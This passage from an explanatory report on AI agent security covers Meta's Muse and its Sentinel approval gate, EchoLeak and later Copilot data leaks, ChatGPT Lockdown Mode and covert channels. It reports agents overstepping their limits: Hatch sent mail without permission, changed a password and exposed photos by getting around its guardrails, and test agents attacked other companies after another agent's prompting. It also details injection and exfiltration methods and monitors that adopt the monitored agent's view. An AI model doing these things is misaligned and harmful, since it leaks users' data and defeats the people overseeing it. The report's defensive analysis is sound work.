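Meta's Muse is more separate from the user's computer than an agent with its own Windows account. Each user's agent runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine (VM), a software imitation of a separate computer. The VM also holds the user's data. Meta (2026) released Muse in the United States on September 8 and promised that no other user's agent could reach that VM.

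Users then connect Muse to services such as email, calendars and payments. It can send mail, fill in web forms and keep working after the user closes the app. In one of Meta's examples, which resembles Green's business dinner, Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party.

### How Muse gets an action approved

The program that runs the model and its tools has its own isolated cell inside the VM. When Muse tries to do something outside the VM, a separate component called Sentinel checks whether a policy already permits it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). If none does, the user gets an approval request. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can also block an action outright. Meta says Muse cannot override it.

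Green describes Sentinel as deterministic, although Meta calls it an "agent", which could suggest that a second language model makes the decisions. In his account, separate classifiers judge whether an action is safe, and Sentinel makes the decision. Muse has no access to the classifiers or Sentinel.

| Part of the design | What it does | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Separates one user's agent and data from everyone else's | Deterministic |
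| Credential storage | Lets Muse use passwords and cards without seeing them | Deterministic |
| Safety classifiers | Judge whether an action is safe | Probabilistic |
| Sentinel | Allows an action, blocks it or asks the user | Deterministic, unless its decision depends on the classifiers |
| Approval | Lets the user refuse an action | Depends on the user's attention |

If Sentinel must ask before every email, planted text cannot stop it from asking. But if it allows whatever the classifiers label safe, an attacker only has to mislead the classifiers. Green notes that the "bad things" the classifiers look for are unspecified, so it is hard to tell how much of Muse's protection depends on them.

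Muse uses surrogate tokens in place of real credentials, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), and it can pay with a single-use card number. A hijacked model cannot reveal a password it has never seen, but it can still misuse an account that the system has signed it in to.

Users can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving reflexively. Muse therefore asks before sensitive actions but not before lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. David Singleton, a Meta engineering executive, has said that approval requests reach the user without passing through the model. This prevents a prompt injection from rewording the request, but the model still wrote the email that the user is approving.

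Meta's policies bar the company from looking inside users' VMs, but Singleton acknowledged that it technically could. Before the end of 2026, Meta plans to introduce a version that encrypts the whole VM with a key only the user holds. Like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, this would protect data from the company running the servers, but it would not stop Muse from following instructions in a stranger's email.

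Anthropic runs code for its Claude chatbot in a temporary container with no access to the user's files. The company describes both the possible damage and what Claude can do there as minimal. Muse has to keep the user's data and stay connected to real accounts, so a mistake or an attack can do much more harm.

### Five incidents from testing

Before the release, Meta employees tested the agent under the name Hatch. The accounts of what went wrong come from the press. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* reported on the incidents in early September, and Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* describes five of them.

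In August, an employee reported that Hatch had accessed Gmail and then changed the password of the employee's account on a health-tracking website without consent. A second tester told Hatch to check before sending an email, but it sent one without permission. A third wanted a hotel booking, but Hatch moved the tester's Chase Travel points into a Hyatt account instead. It directed a fourth employee to place an order on a scam website.

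In the fifth case, Hatch revealed a password stored in a Gmail account. Drecksler (2026), in *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent*, adds that Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of Signal, got it to do this by emailing the account. This is the only one of the five cases that was clearly a hijacking. The password change, the unapproved email and the misdirected points look like mistakes, since the reports mention no outsider giving instructions. The scam site presumably deceived Hatch much as it would deceive a person, without planting any commands.

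| What Hatch did | Cause | Would isolation have stopped it? | Would narrower permissions? | Would a confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a password | Mistake | No | Probably, if Hatch could not read password-reset emails | Yes, if it named the change |
| Sent an email | Mistake | No | Yes, with permission only to read | Yes |
| Moved travel points | Mistake | No | Yes, but without access to the points it could not have used them for a hotel | Yes, if it showed where they were going |
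| Recommended a scam site | Deception | No | Only with a list of approved shops | Probably not, if the user did not recognise the scam |
| Revealed a password | Hijacking | No | Yes, if Hatch could not write to strangers | Probably, if the user read the reply |

Isolation would not have helped in any of these cases, because Hatch was using access its testers had given it. In the case of the unapproved email, the tester had told Hatch to ask first, but this was only an instruction to the model, which did not follow it. A confirmation step enforced outside the model would have held the email back.

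According to a person familiar with the work, all of these incidents happened before Meta added its current safety layer. A "hard gate" now pauses the agent for approval before it sends mail, opens a browser or connects to a network. Meta also added checks for fraudulent websites and a vault for password-reset links and two-factor login codes. The vault addresses a weakness in credential storage by covering secrets that arrive by email. The system can protect these secrets only if it recognises them before the model reads the message.

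The gate is also consistent with the Agents Rule of Two, guidance that Meta developed partly from Willison's lethal trifecta. Under this rule, an agent should not act unsupervised if, in one session, it can read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. Muse can do all three when it handles someone's mail, so under the rule it needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

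Meta had delayed the release in April to improve security, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the extra work had brought Muse up to the company's "minimum bar" for release, but that nobody could rule out mistakes. Employees were still reporting serious flaws in the week of the launch. When one tester asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos.

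### What employees reported after the launch

By November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* reports that Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions since the launch. One employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta had promised that Muse would check with the user before buying anything, so either the check failed or Sentinel treated the booking as already authorised. Another tester said the agent had mistakenly signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month, up from $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*.

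Meta called the examples Reuters found "isolated incidents". It also pointed out that employees test versions of Muse that the public cannot use, so the reports may not reflect how often the released version fails. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does, so a user of the public version could have to pay for a similar booking.

Some of the posts suggested that the isolation itself might have failed. Among its usual messages about tides and fishing weather, Muse sent one employee the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Meta said it had already fixed the problem and that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, in which the model invented the information. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. If they were, private data had crossed between users,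 which Meta built the VMs to prevent.

Muse could also read Signal messages without being connected to the app. One employee was surprised when it reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read notifications, which can contain the text of incoming messages. Reuters then ran tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Muse retrieved Signal messages through Android notifications. It also retrieved them on a Mac, using accessibility and screenshot permissions, but the same requests failed on an iPhone.

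These tests are some of the best evidence for the operating-system makers' position. The same agent received the same request on several devices, and each device's operating system and permissions determined whether it could read the messages. Isolating Muse in the cloud made no difference, because the messages came from the user's device.

Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That can be true even if the user did not realise that permission to read notifications would expose Signal messages. Meredith Whittaker wants apps to be able to declare themselves off limits to agents, and she wants operating systems to enforce this. Such a rule would protect people like the employee's sister, who had no say in what Muse could read. It would also prevent Muse from finding Mike's allergy if he had mentioned it only on Signal.

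### Whether another model has to guard the agent

Something has to inspect what passes in and out of the sandbox, and Green expects firms to use a cheaper model for this. That model must itself be fairly intelligent, and firms must, in Green's words, "hope you can trust the lunkhead to contain the wizard". Trusting one model to guard another leaves them with much the same problem they started with.

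As evidence, Green cites analysts at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review transcripts of another agent's attack and found that Sol often uncritically adopted that agent's point of view. Green advises treating this finding with caution, but it does show that a monitoring model can fail because it reads the monitored agent's reasoning, even if it is capable enough to understand that reasoning.

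The Hatch incidents support Green's view that isolation is not enough, since all five involved access that the agent already had. They give less support to his view that the guard must be a model, because a fixed rule requiring approval before every email would have stopped the unapproved message without Sentinel having to interpret its content.

A fixed rule works if ordinary code can identify the action, as it can when Muse sends mail through a connected service. But Muse also operates a browser, where clicks are as hard to classify as Gemini's taps on Android screens. A hard gate that requires the user's approval before Muse opens a browser avoids this problem, but at that point the user has little idea what Muse will do on the websites it visits.

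The hijacked dinner booking, with the user's private conversations in the special requests box, would be even harder to catch. The VM remains intact and Muse never sees the user's card number. Sentinel finds that Muse is trying to send a form to the restaurant, which is part of the task. A classifier might flag the sentence about Mike's affair, or the user might notice it if the approval request shows the whole form. If the user has already authorised restaurant bookings, the classifier is the only remaining check.

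Many security specialists think AI firms have not yet tried containment properly, so they reject the conclusion that it has reached its limits. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models under test had gone online and got past other companies' security. These critics think such incidents show that firms need better infrastructure, and security teams with the authority to overrule researchers. Green agrees that the firms have done containment badly, and says that as a result nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame.

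The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also points out that companies deploying agents can use established deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Muse's default access to Android notifications does not meet that standard, and Meta could remove it without any advance in AI.

The critics' argument is strongest for laboratories, where the main danger is that an agent escapes. The reports about Muse do not describe it breaking out of its VM. A stronger VM would not have prevented any of the five Hatch incidents, though narrower permissions would have prevented several. But an agent that plans dinners still needs to read private messages and write to other people, and better engineering cannot remove the risk of combining the two.

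### A worm that spreads through ordinary messages

Green calls Muse's design "lovely" but expects it to be hit eventually by a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next. An agent would receive a message with instructions to do something harmful and then send the same instructions to its user's contacts. A contact's agent would read the message, follow it and pass it on. Each agent would stay inside its own VM and use the email or WhatsApp access its owner had given it.

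Such a worm would need agents that a message can hijack and that will then pass the message on. There is good evidence that a message can hijack an agent. Marlinspike hijacked Hatch this way, and Willison (2026) describes an email that hijacked the assistant in the mail app Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant submitted the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical ones, to a form the attacker controlled.

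*Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) reports a related problem, in which strangers persuaded Meta's customer support chatbot to let them take over other people's Instagram accounts. The bot was a confused deputy even though the strangers gave their instructions directly in the chat rather than through an indirect injection.

The evidence that agents will pass on an attack comes mainly from OpenAI. Its researchers found that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections. OpenAI also reported that agents in separate sandboxes changed their behaviour after reading instructions left by other agents. One agent had judged an attack on another company to be "clearly unethical", but reversed that judgement when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

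Those agents were in training and testing systems, where they had divided up work among themselves. A personal agent might be more suspicious of a message from someone else's agent, although it might also trust one from its owner's friend. When Green wrote in autumn 2026, nobody had seen a worm of this kind outside research.

Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent infects on average. In an example with invented figures, each hijacked agent messages 100 contacts, 10% of them have an agent that reads the message, and 30% of those agents obey it. Each hijacked agent then infects three more, and the worm grows quickly. If users have to approve outgoing messages and let through only one in five, the average falls to 0.6 and the worm dies out.

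Muse's approval step for email could therefore stop an epidemic even if some users approve messages without reading them. It would do much less if many users had given their agents standing permission to send. Filters could also reduce the spread, although the attacker could have each agent reword the message to avoid them. A worm can die out even if filters and approvals miss some copies, so Green seems too pessimistic about worms when he compares this contest to spam filtering and antivirus software, where he thinks defenders have been losing for thirty years. But an attacker who wants one particular person's mail needs only one message to get through.

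## EchoLeak: data leaving Microsoft 365 Copilot by a permitted route

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's private data. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, including Word, Outlook and Teams, answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. The victim didn't have to open the email, and the data left through a Microsoft service that Copilot's security rules allowed. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim published its findings on June 11.

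The EchoLeak attack worked because displaying Copilot's answer could also send data out. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) based on the public record, reports that Copilot could not send email on its own. Copilot read private files and strangers' mail, but it only produced an answer on the user's screen, so it seemed to lack one part of the lethal trifecta, a way to send data out.

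### How an answer can leak data

A chatbot writes its answer as text with formatting marks, which the browser turns into headings, links and pictures. The mark for a picture includes a web address, and the browser requests that address as soon as it displays the answer. If a hijacked model puts a secret in that address, the secret reaches whoever runs the server, as the meeting titles did in the attack on Gemini. This works even if the image doesn't exist. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

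The model doesn't need a tool or a permission for this, because it only writes text. The browser makes the request, as it would for any picture.

Aim disclosed EchoLeak in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Willison, in a post with the same title, called the attack an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral therefore exaggerate when they call prompt injection before EchoLeak largely theoretical. According to Ravia, the earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or could steal only limited kinds of data. EchoLeak had neither restriction, and it bypassed several defences Microsoft had built against this kind of theft.

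### The barriers the email got past

The email first had to reach the model. When an employee asks a question, Copilot retrieves relevant emails and documents and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker can't know what the victim will ask, so Aim wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each one. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot scans mail in the background, but in Aim's account nothing happens until the user asks a question that causes Copilot to retrieve the email.

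Microsoft used a classifier to keep planted instructions away from the model, which works only if such instructions look different from ordinary mail. Aim wrote its email as though the instructions were for the employee, and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Office mail is full of requests to find, collect and summarise things, so the classifier had little evidence that Aim's email was an attack. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training such a classifier.

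**The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers before users could click them. The filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses, although its designers had assumed it would recognise them all. It missed the same notations for images. Unlike the classifier, the filter was deterministic, so it let these notations through every time.

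The browser still refused to load images from the attacker's server because Copilot's web page had a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material. The list for images had nearly 30 entries, most of them Microsoft's own services, including SharePoint, Teams and Bing. This egress control relied on approved sites not passing on the data they received.

Some of the approved sites fetch other web addresses on request. Aim found one such function in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar function in Teams had no such requirement. The browser sent Teams a request containing the attacker's web address, with the stolen data included in that address. Teams then fetched the address, which sent the data to the attacker. The function's designers presumably thought it harmless because fetching a public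 web page for a user usually is.

The email also included an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. No step in the attack required the user's approval, so even a careful user had no opportunity to stop it.

### Why access control raised no objection

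Copilot works with its user's permissions. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that these limit each employee to their own data, which can still include sensitive material. The access system let Copilot retrieve a confidential file because the employee was allowed to read it. The browser then allowed the image request because Teams was an approved site.

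Both answers were correct, but the image's address now contained text from the file, and a stranger's email had caused Copilot to put it there. Neither check covered this. Detecting it would require data-flow tracking, as in Apple's timer example.

Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The compiler's user had an account on the machine, whereas the EchoLeak attacker had no access to Copilot and needed only an employee's email address.

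The attack could take anything in the model's context, which included the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved. In Green's dinner example, an assistant that couldn't book a table or write to the guests could still leak the conversation about Mike's affair. The user would only have to ask a question that made the assistant retrieve both that conversation and the attacker's email.

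### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft's notice on the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, describes it as "AI command injection". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

Microsoft still took about five months from Aim's report to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman this was on the "(very) high side". Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Gruss said part of the delay came from finding the right teams and explaining a new kind of flaw to them.

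In July, Microsoft (2025) said that it assumes some injections will succeed and tries to prevent them from doing harm, preferably with deterministic controls. For example, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route instead of relying on the model to refuse. It also said that it looks beyond each reported flaw to "the general class of issues, including variants". Two disclosures in 2026 give some idea of how well this approach has worked.

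Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 15, 2026) describes an attack that required one click. The victim followed a link to Microsoft's real website, and Copilot's search page treated text in the link as a request. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email, which might include a login code, into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved site, whose image search fetched the attacker's address.

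On December 3, the team that disclosed EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, disclosed three more vulnerabilities under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, the attacks began with an email and required no click. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that one of them again used an image and Bing. In another, Copilot created a document containing a web address that included the stolen data, and a Microsoft service that processes files in the background opened the address. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen after the chat had ended.

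The third leak used the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers got past the block and sent the data directly to an outside server. The other leaks used services that were allowed to make outside requests, whereas this one depended on a failure of the sandbox.

| Leak | What the victim did | What contacted the attacker's server | When Microsoft fixed it |
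|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Bing's image search | By June 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak, through images | Used Copilot normally | Bing | November 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak, through documents | Used Copilot normally | A background file service | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, through code | Used Copilot normally | Copilot's code sandbox | September 17, 2026 |

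These cases suggest that Microsoft's repairs closed particular routes but left the general weakness in place. Bing was already on the list of approved image sites that Aim published in 2025, and researchers used it to send out stolen data twice in the next 18 months, though perhaps through different functions. The injection filter also failed much as it had before. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but obeyed one presented as "a routine business requirement". Cato concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak.

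Microsoft did get faster at repairing flaws. The researchers reported the ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, so even the slowest repair took less than four months. Copilot had also gained abilities since 2025, and new ones such as creating files can give an attacker new ways to get data out.

### What a broader repair would cost

Microsoft could close the image route more thoroughly by having Copilot refuse to load any image whose address the model had written, or by approving only sites that never fetch other addresses. Users would lose some pictures from their answers, but little else. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict image policy to block both the automatic loading and the relay through Teams, although they did not test any defences. Varonis advises companies to treat every approved site that fetches addresses for users as a possible leak.

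An image policy would not have stopped the leak through documents, because the browser did not make that request. Microsoft would have to apply the same rule to every service that opens an address the model wrote. Cutting off network access, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode partly does, blocks more routes but also disables more features.

Another option is to keep strangers' text away from private data. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when the user explicitly asks. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes optional Microsoft settings that stop Copilot from processing external emails, and warns that these settings may make Copilot less useful. A company might accept such restrictions for questions about its own policies. They would work badly for the business dinner, where the guests' replies and the restaurant's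 confirmation all come from outside.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before customers were affected, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had been targeted, though Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, "real-world" means that it worked on a product in commercial use. Cato also knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, and Varonis reports a demonstration of SearchLeak but no victims.

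Victims would have had little to report, since the attack hid its source and left at most a broken image. Microsoft runs the servers and can look for signs of an attack much more easily than they can, but its statement did not explain how it had checked. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that criminals did not use EchoLeak widely, but weaker evidence that nobody used it once against a carefully chosen target.

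The disclosures also don't show how often an attack would succeed. Ravia reports that the email worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate. Finding these flaws took skill, and Aim spent about three months learning how Copilot operated before it had a working attack. For ReLeak, however, the researchers had AI agents write and test the malicious prompts, and attackers can do the same.

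## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: restricting the network

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a setting called Lockdown Mode that closes many routes for leaking data at once, whereas Microsoft closed Copilot's one at a time. In this mode, ChatGPT can still read private files and text written by strangers, but it loses most of its access to the live web and other services, and therefore most of its ways to send data out.

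OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on February 13, 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On June 4 it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to self-serve business accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as intended for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and unnecessary for most people.

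### What users give up

The restrictions below come from the current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | What the user loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Live pages | Saved copies, which may be missing or out of date |
| Images | Pictures from the web, and possibly all pictures in ordinary answers | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Both features | Ordinary chat |
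| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Network access for the code ChatGPT writes there | Code that needs no network |
| Data analysis | Files that ChatGPT downloads itself | Files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | Live access and changes that conflict with the mode's protections | Some reading of data already copied |
| Finances and shopping agents | Both features | Ordinary chat |

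The row on connected apps matters most for a personal assistant. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT could still use data already synced from an app, because searching that copy does not trigger a live request. Company administrators choose which apps and actions to leave on, so protection depends partly on their choices. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and any action whose results an attacker might see.

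OpenAI says Lockdown Mode disables features deterministically. Willison (2026) welcomed this because the mode does not rely on an AI system, which an attacker could also mislead, to judge what data may leave. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker.

By default, ChatGPT relies on a safeguard called Safe Url. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that Safe Url is meant to detect when a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Lockdown Mode prevents the live request altogether, so it doesn't need to recognise private information.

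OpenAI warns that data could still get out through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that data could escape through the feature that previews web pages inside ChatGPT. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

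### Other ways to restrict the exits

Egress control can be as simple as giving an agent no network connection, so that it can use only what it already has. Even this takes careful engineering. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reports that Check Point found a hidden way to get data out of the isolated container where ChatGPT runs code. The data could leak through the system that looks up web addresses, and a fix arrived on February 20, a week after OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode.

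A list of approved addresses lets an agent do more, but data could leak through any site on the list, as EchoLeak showed with Teams. Willison describes two other cases. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could by default connect only to approved domains. One of them was Anthropic's own, where an attacker with an account could collect uploaded files. Salesforce's agent had an expired domain on its approved list, so researchers registered the domain and received the data.

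Cached pages are copies that the provider saved earlier. Reading one sends no request to the site, so a hijacked model can't leak stolen text to the site's owner by hiding it in a request. The provider still sees what the model looks up, and the copies go out of date.

For mail and messages, the equivalent of an address list is a list of approved recipients. Even the user's own address can be risky to include. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and that images in such an email could send data to an outside server when the user opened the email.

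Security engineers already treat control of outbound network connections as a basic requirement for coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) lists it as mandatory, along with blocks on writing outside the agent's working folder and on changing configuration files. NVIDIA recommends short lists of approved addresses and a fresh approval from the user for any other connection. The operating system should enforce the limits, because a check inside the agent's own software can lose track of what happens once one program starts another.

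Inspecting the agent's answers would be a poor substitute for restricting the network. In the experiments in *Silent Egress* (2026), such checks missed 95% of the successful leaks because the agent gave the user an ordinary answer while its tools sent out the data.

NVIDIA's advice suits coding agents better than personal ones. A coding agent often needs only a few known sites for documentation and software packages, but a personal agent may need to contact any restaurant its user chooses.

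Asking users to approve each new connection also has a weakness, because they may approve dangerous ones. Willison cites an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. This is much more direct evidence about agents than the old studies of browser warnings. However, the study tested coding commands, and people might be more careful with a request that showed their own private messages.

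Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which its coding agent, Claude Code, works without constantly asking the user for approval. Anthropic estimated that it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In a separate test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. If defences like this hold up, strict network limits will be harder to justify for everyday coding. Willison wants more independent confirmation first. The 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can look for one that wasn't tested.

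### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were trying to stop programs from leaking data long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described how hard it is for a customer to run someone else's program on private data and be sure it cannot pass that data to the program's owner.

He identified three ways a program can leak data. It can leave the data in storage that the program's owner can read, such as a temporary file. It can misuse a legitimate channel, for example by encoding data in the bill it sends its owner. It can also use a covert channel, one not intended for communication. For example, a program could alternate between heavy and light use of a shared computer, and another program could read the message from the changes in speed.

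The strictest solution would forbid the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even ordinary operating system services can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer should determine everything the program puts into the channels that could leak. A customer willing to accept some leakage could choose a less demanding option and limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

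Shared storage creates the same problem for isolated agents. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reports that the code sandboxes of different ChatGPT users could all reach one internal OpenAI service, where one account could leave data for another to read. Check Point Research published the finding on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI has withdrawn the service.

Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between uses. Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory feature, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat. If ChatGPT saved something private to memory during a locked chat, a hijacked model might later send it out from an unlocked one. A planted instruction could persist in the same way, like the label in Apple's timer example. A user who wants strict confinement may therefore want to turn off memory as well.

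### How much a choice can carry

An agent can leak data without writing any of it down. Suppose it may open any of 1,024 approved addresses and can't change or add to them. An attacker who sees which address it opens learns which of 1,024 possibilities it chose. The information in one choice among *k* equally likely options is log₂ *k* bits, so each request can carry

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so it holds log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. Two requests, each to one of 1,024 addresses, can carry 20 bits. That gives 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 ordered pairs of addresses, enough for every code to have its own pair. The attacker has to see the order of the requests, because there are only 524,800 pairs if order doesn't count.

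*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) uses the same formula for web agents and also measures channels based on the number, order, timing and size of requests. Of the six channels it compares, the choice of address gave the best balance of capacity, reliability and resources required of the attacker.

Anthropic has already closed a leak of this kind in its Claude chatbot. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how a researcher, Ayush Paul, got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer through its choice of links on a page he controlled. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetched.

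The attack requires that the agent can choose which page to visit and that someone can see its choice. The owner of a site with 1,024 pages can see which ones the agent visits. If the addresses instead belong to 1,024 unrelated companies, someone who runs only one of the sites learns little more than whether the agent visited it. The agent's choice must also depend on the secret, so a planted instruction has to tell the agent how to choose.

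Removing the agent's choice of what to request closes this channel. An assistant that requests the same weather page at seven every morning sends the same request whatever private data it has read. Similarly, with pre-fetching, the system downloads all 1,024 pages on a fixed schedule and the agent reads them locally, so an outside observer sees the same downloads whichever page the agent needed. This protection would fail if the system fetched a missing page whenever the agent asked for it. OpenAI says that browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests outside the network the company controls.

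If the agent must keep some choice over its requests, reducing how much information that choice can carry protects long secrets better than short ones. At ten bits per request, leaking a 1,000-character conversation, stored at eight bits per character, would take 800 requests, which a limit on the number of requests could prevent. Leaking a login code would take only two. Revealing whether Mike is having an affair takes a single bit, though the attacker would have to know to ask. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent, and proposes measuring and reducing the remaining capacity.

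### The dinner without a live network

Suppose the person planning Green's business dinner uses a personal ChatGPT account in Lockdown Mode and has given ChatGPT copies of the relevant calendar, mail and notes.

| Step | What ChatGPT can do | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a date | Compare the dates in the copies | Ask any guest whose plans are missing |
| Choose a restaurant | Find Mike's allergy and read saved menus | Check that the menu is current |
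| Find a table | Suggest places to try | Look up which tables are free |
| Book and tell the guests | Draft the request and the invitations | Make the booking and send the messages |

ChatGPT can still do most of the reading. Finding a free table requires current information, and the last step requires messaging other people, so neither can happen offline. The user also has to supply any information ChatGPT doesn't have. For example, if Mike mentioned his allergy only in a messaging app, the user has to find that conversation first.

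A more permissive design could let the agent contact one booking service and the guests. Lampson's advice about bills then applies to the booking form. A special requests box can hold an entire private conversation. Without the box, an agent that can choose among 20 evenings and eight times has 160 options, which can carry about 7.3 bits. If the user picks the evening and time, the agent can't send even those bits. But removing the box also means the restaurant won't learn about the allergy unless the form has a fixed list of allergies to tick or the user phones.

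The invitations are harder to restrict this way because people write them in ordinary language, and checking the recipients against a list won't detect a guest's secret in the text. In Lockdown Mode the user sends the invitations, so they have a chance to notice the secret. If they paste the draft without reading it, they will still send the secret.

### Harm that needs no network

Cutting the network does not prevent the injection. OpenAI warns that instructions hidden in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and make its answers wrong. A restaurant's owner could plant text that leads ChatGPT to recommend the restaurant and falsely say that its kitchen uses no Szechuan peppercorn. Mike could end up in hospital even though no private data left the chat.

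Lampson separated this kind of failure from leakage. He knew of no general technical solution for a program that does its job badly, but thought its incorrect results at least gave the customer evidence for a complaint. This helps less with an assistant, because people often ask it questions whose answers they can't easily check. NVIDIA excludes manipulated output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

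An agent with access to the user's computer can also do damage there without a network connection, for example by following an instruction in an uploaded document to delete a folder. ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode has few opportunities for this because Agent Mode is off, but the mode does not change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own list of approved domains. Coding agents routinely edit files and run commands, so they need limits on what they can change as well as what they can send. NVIDIA's other two mandatory controls provide some of that protection, but an agent that is allowed to write anywhere in its working folder can still ruin the work inside it.

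## CaMeL and data-flow tracking: checking where data may go

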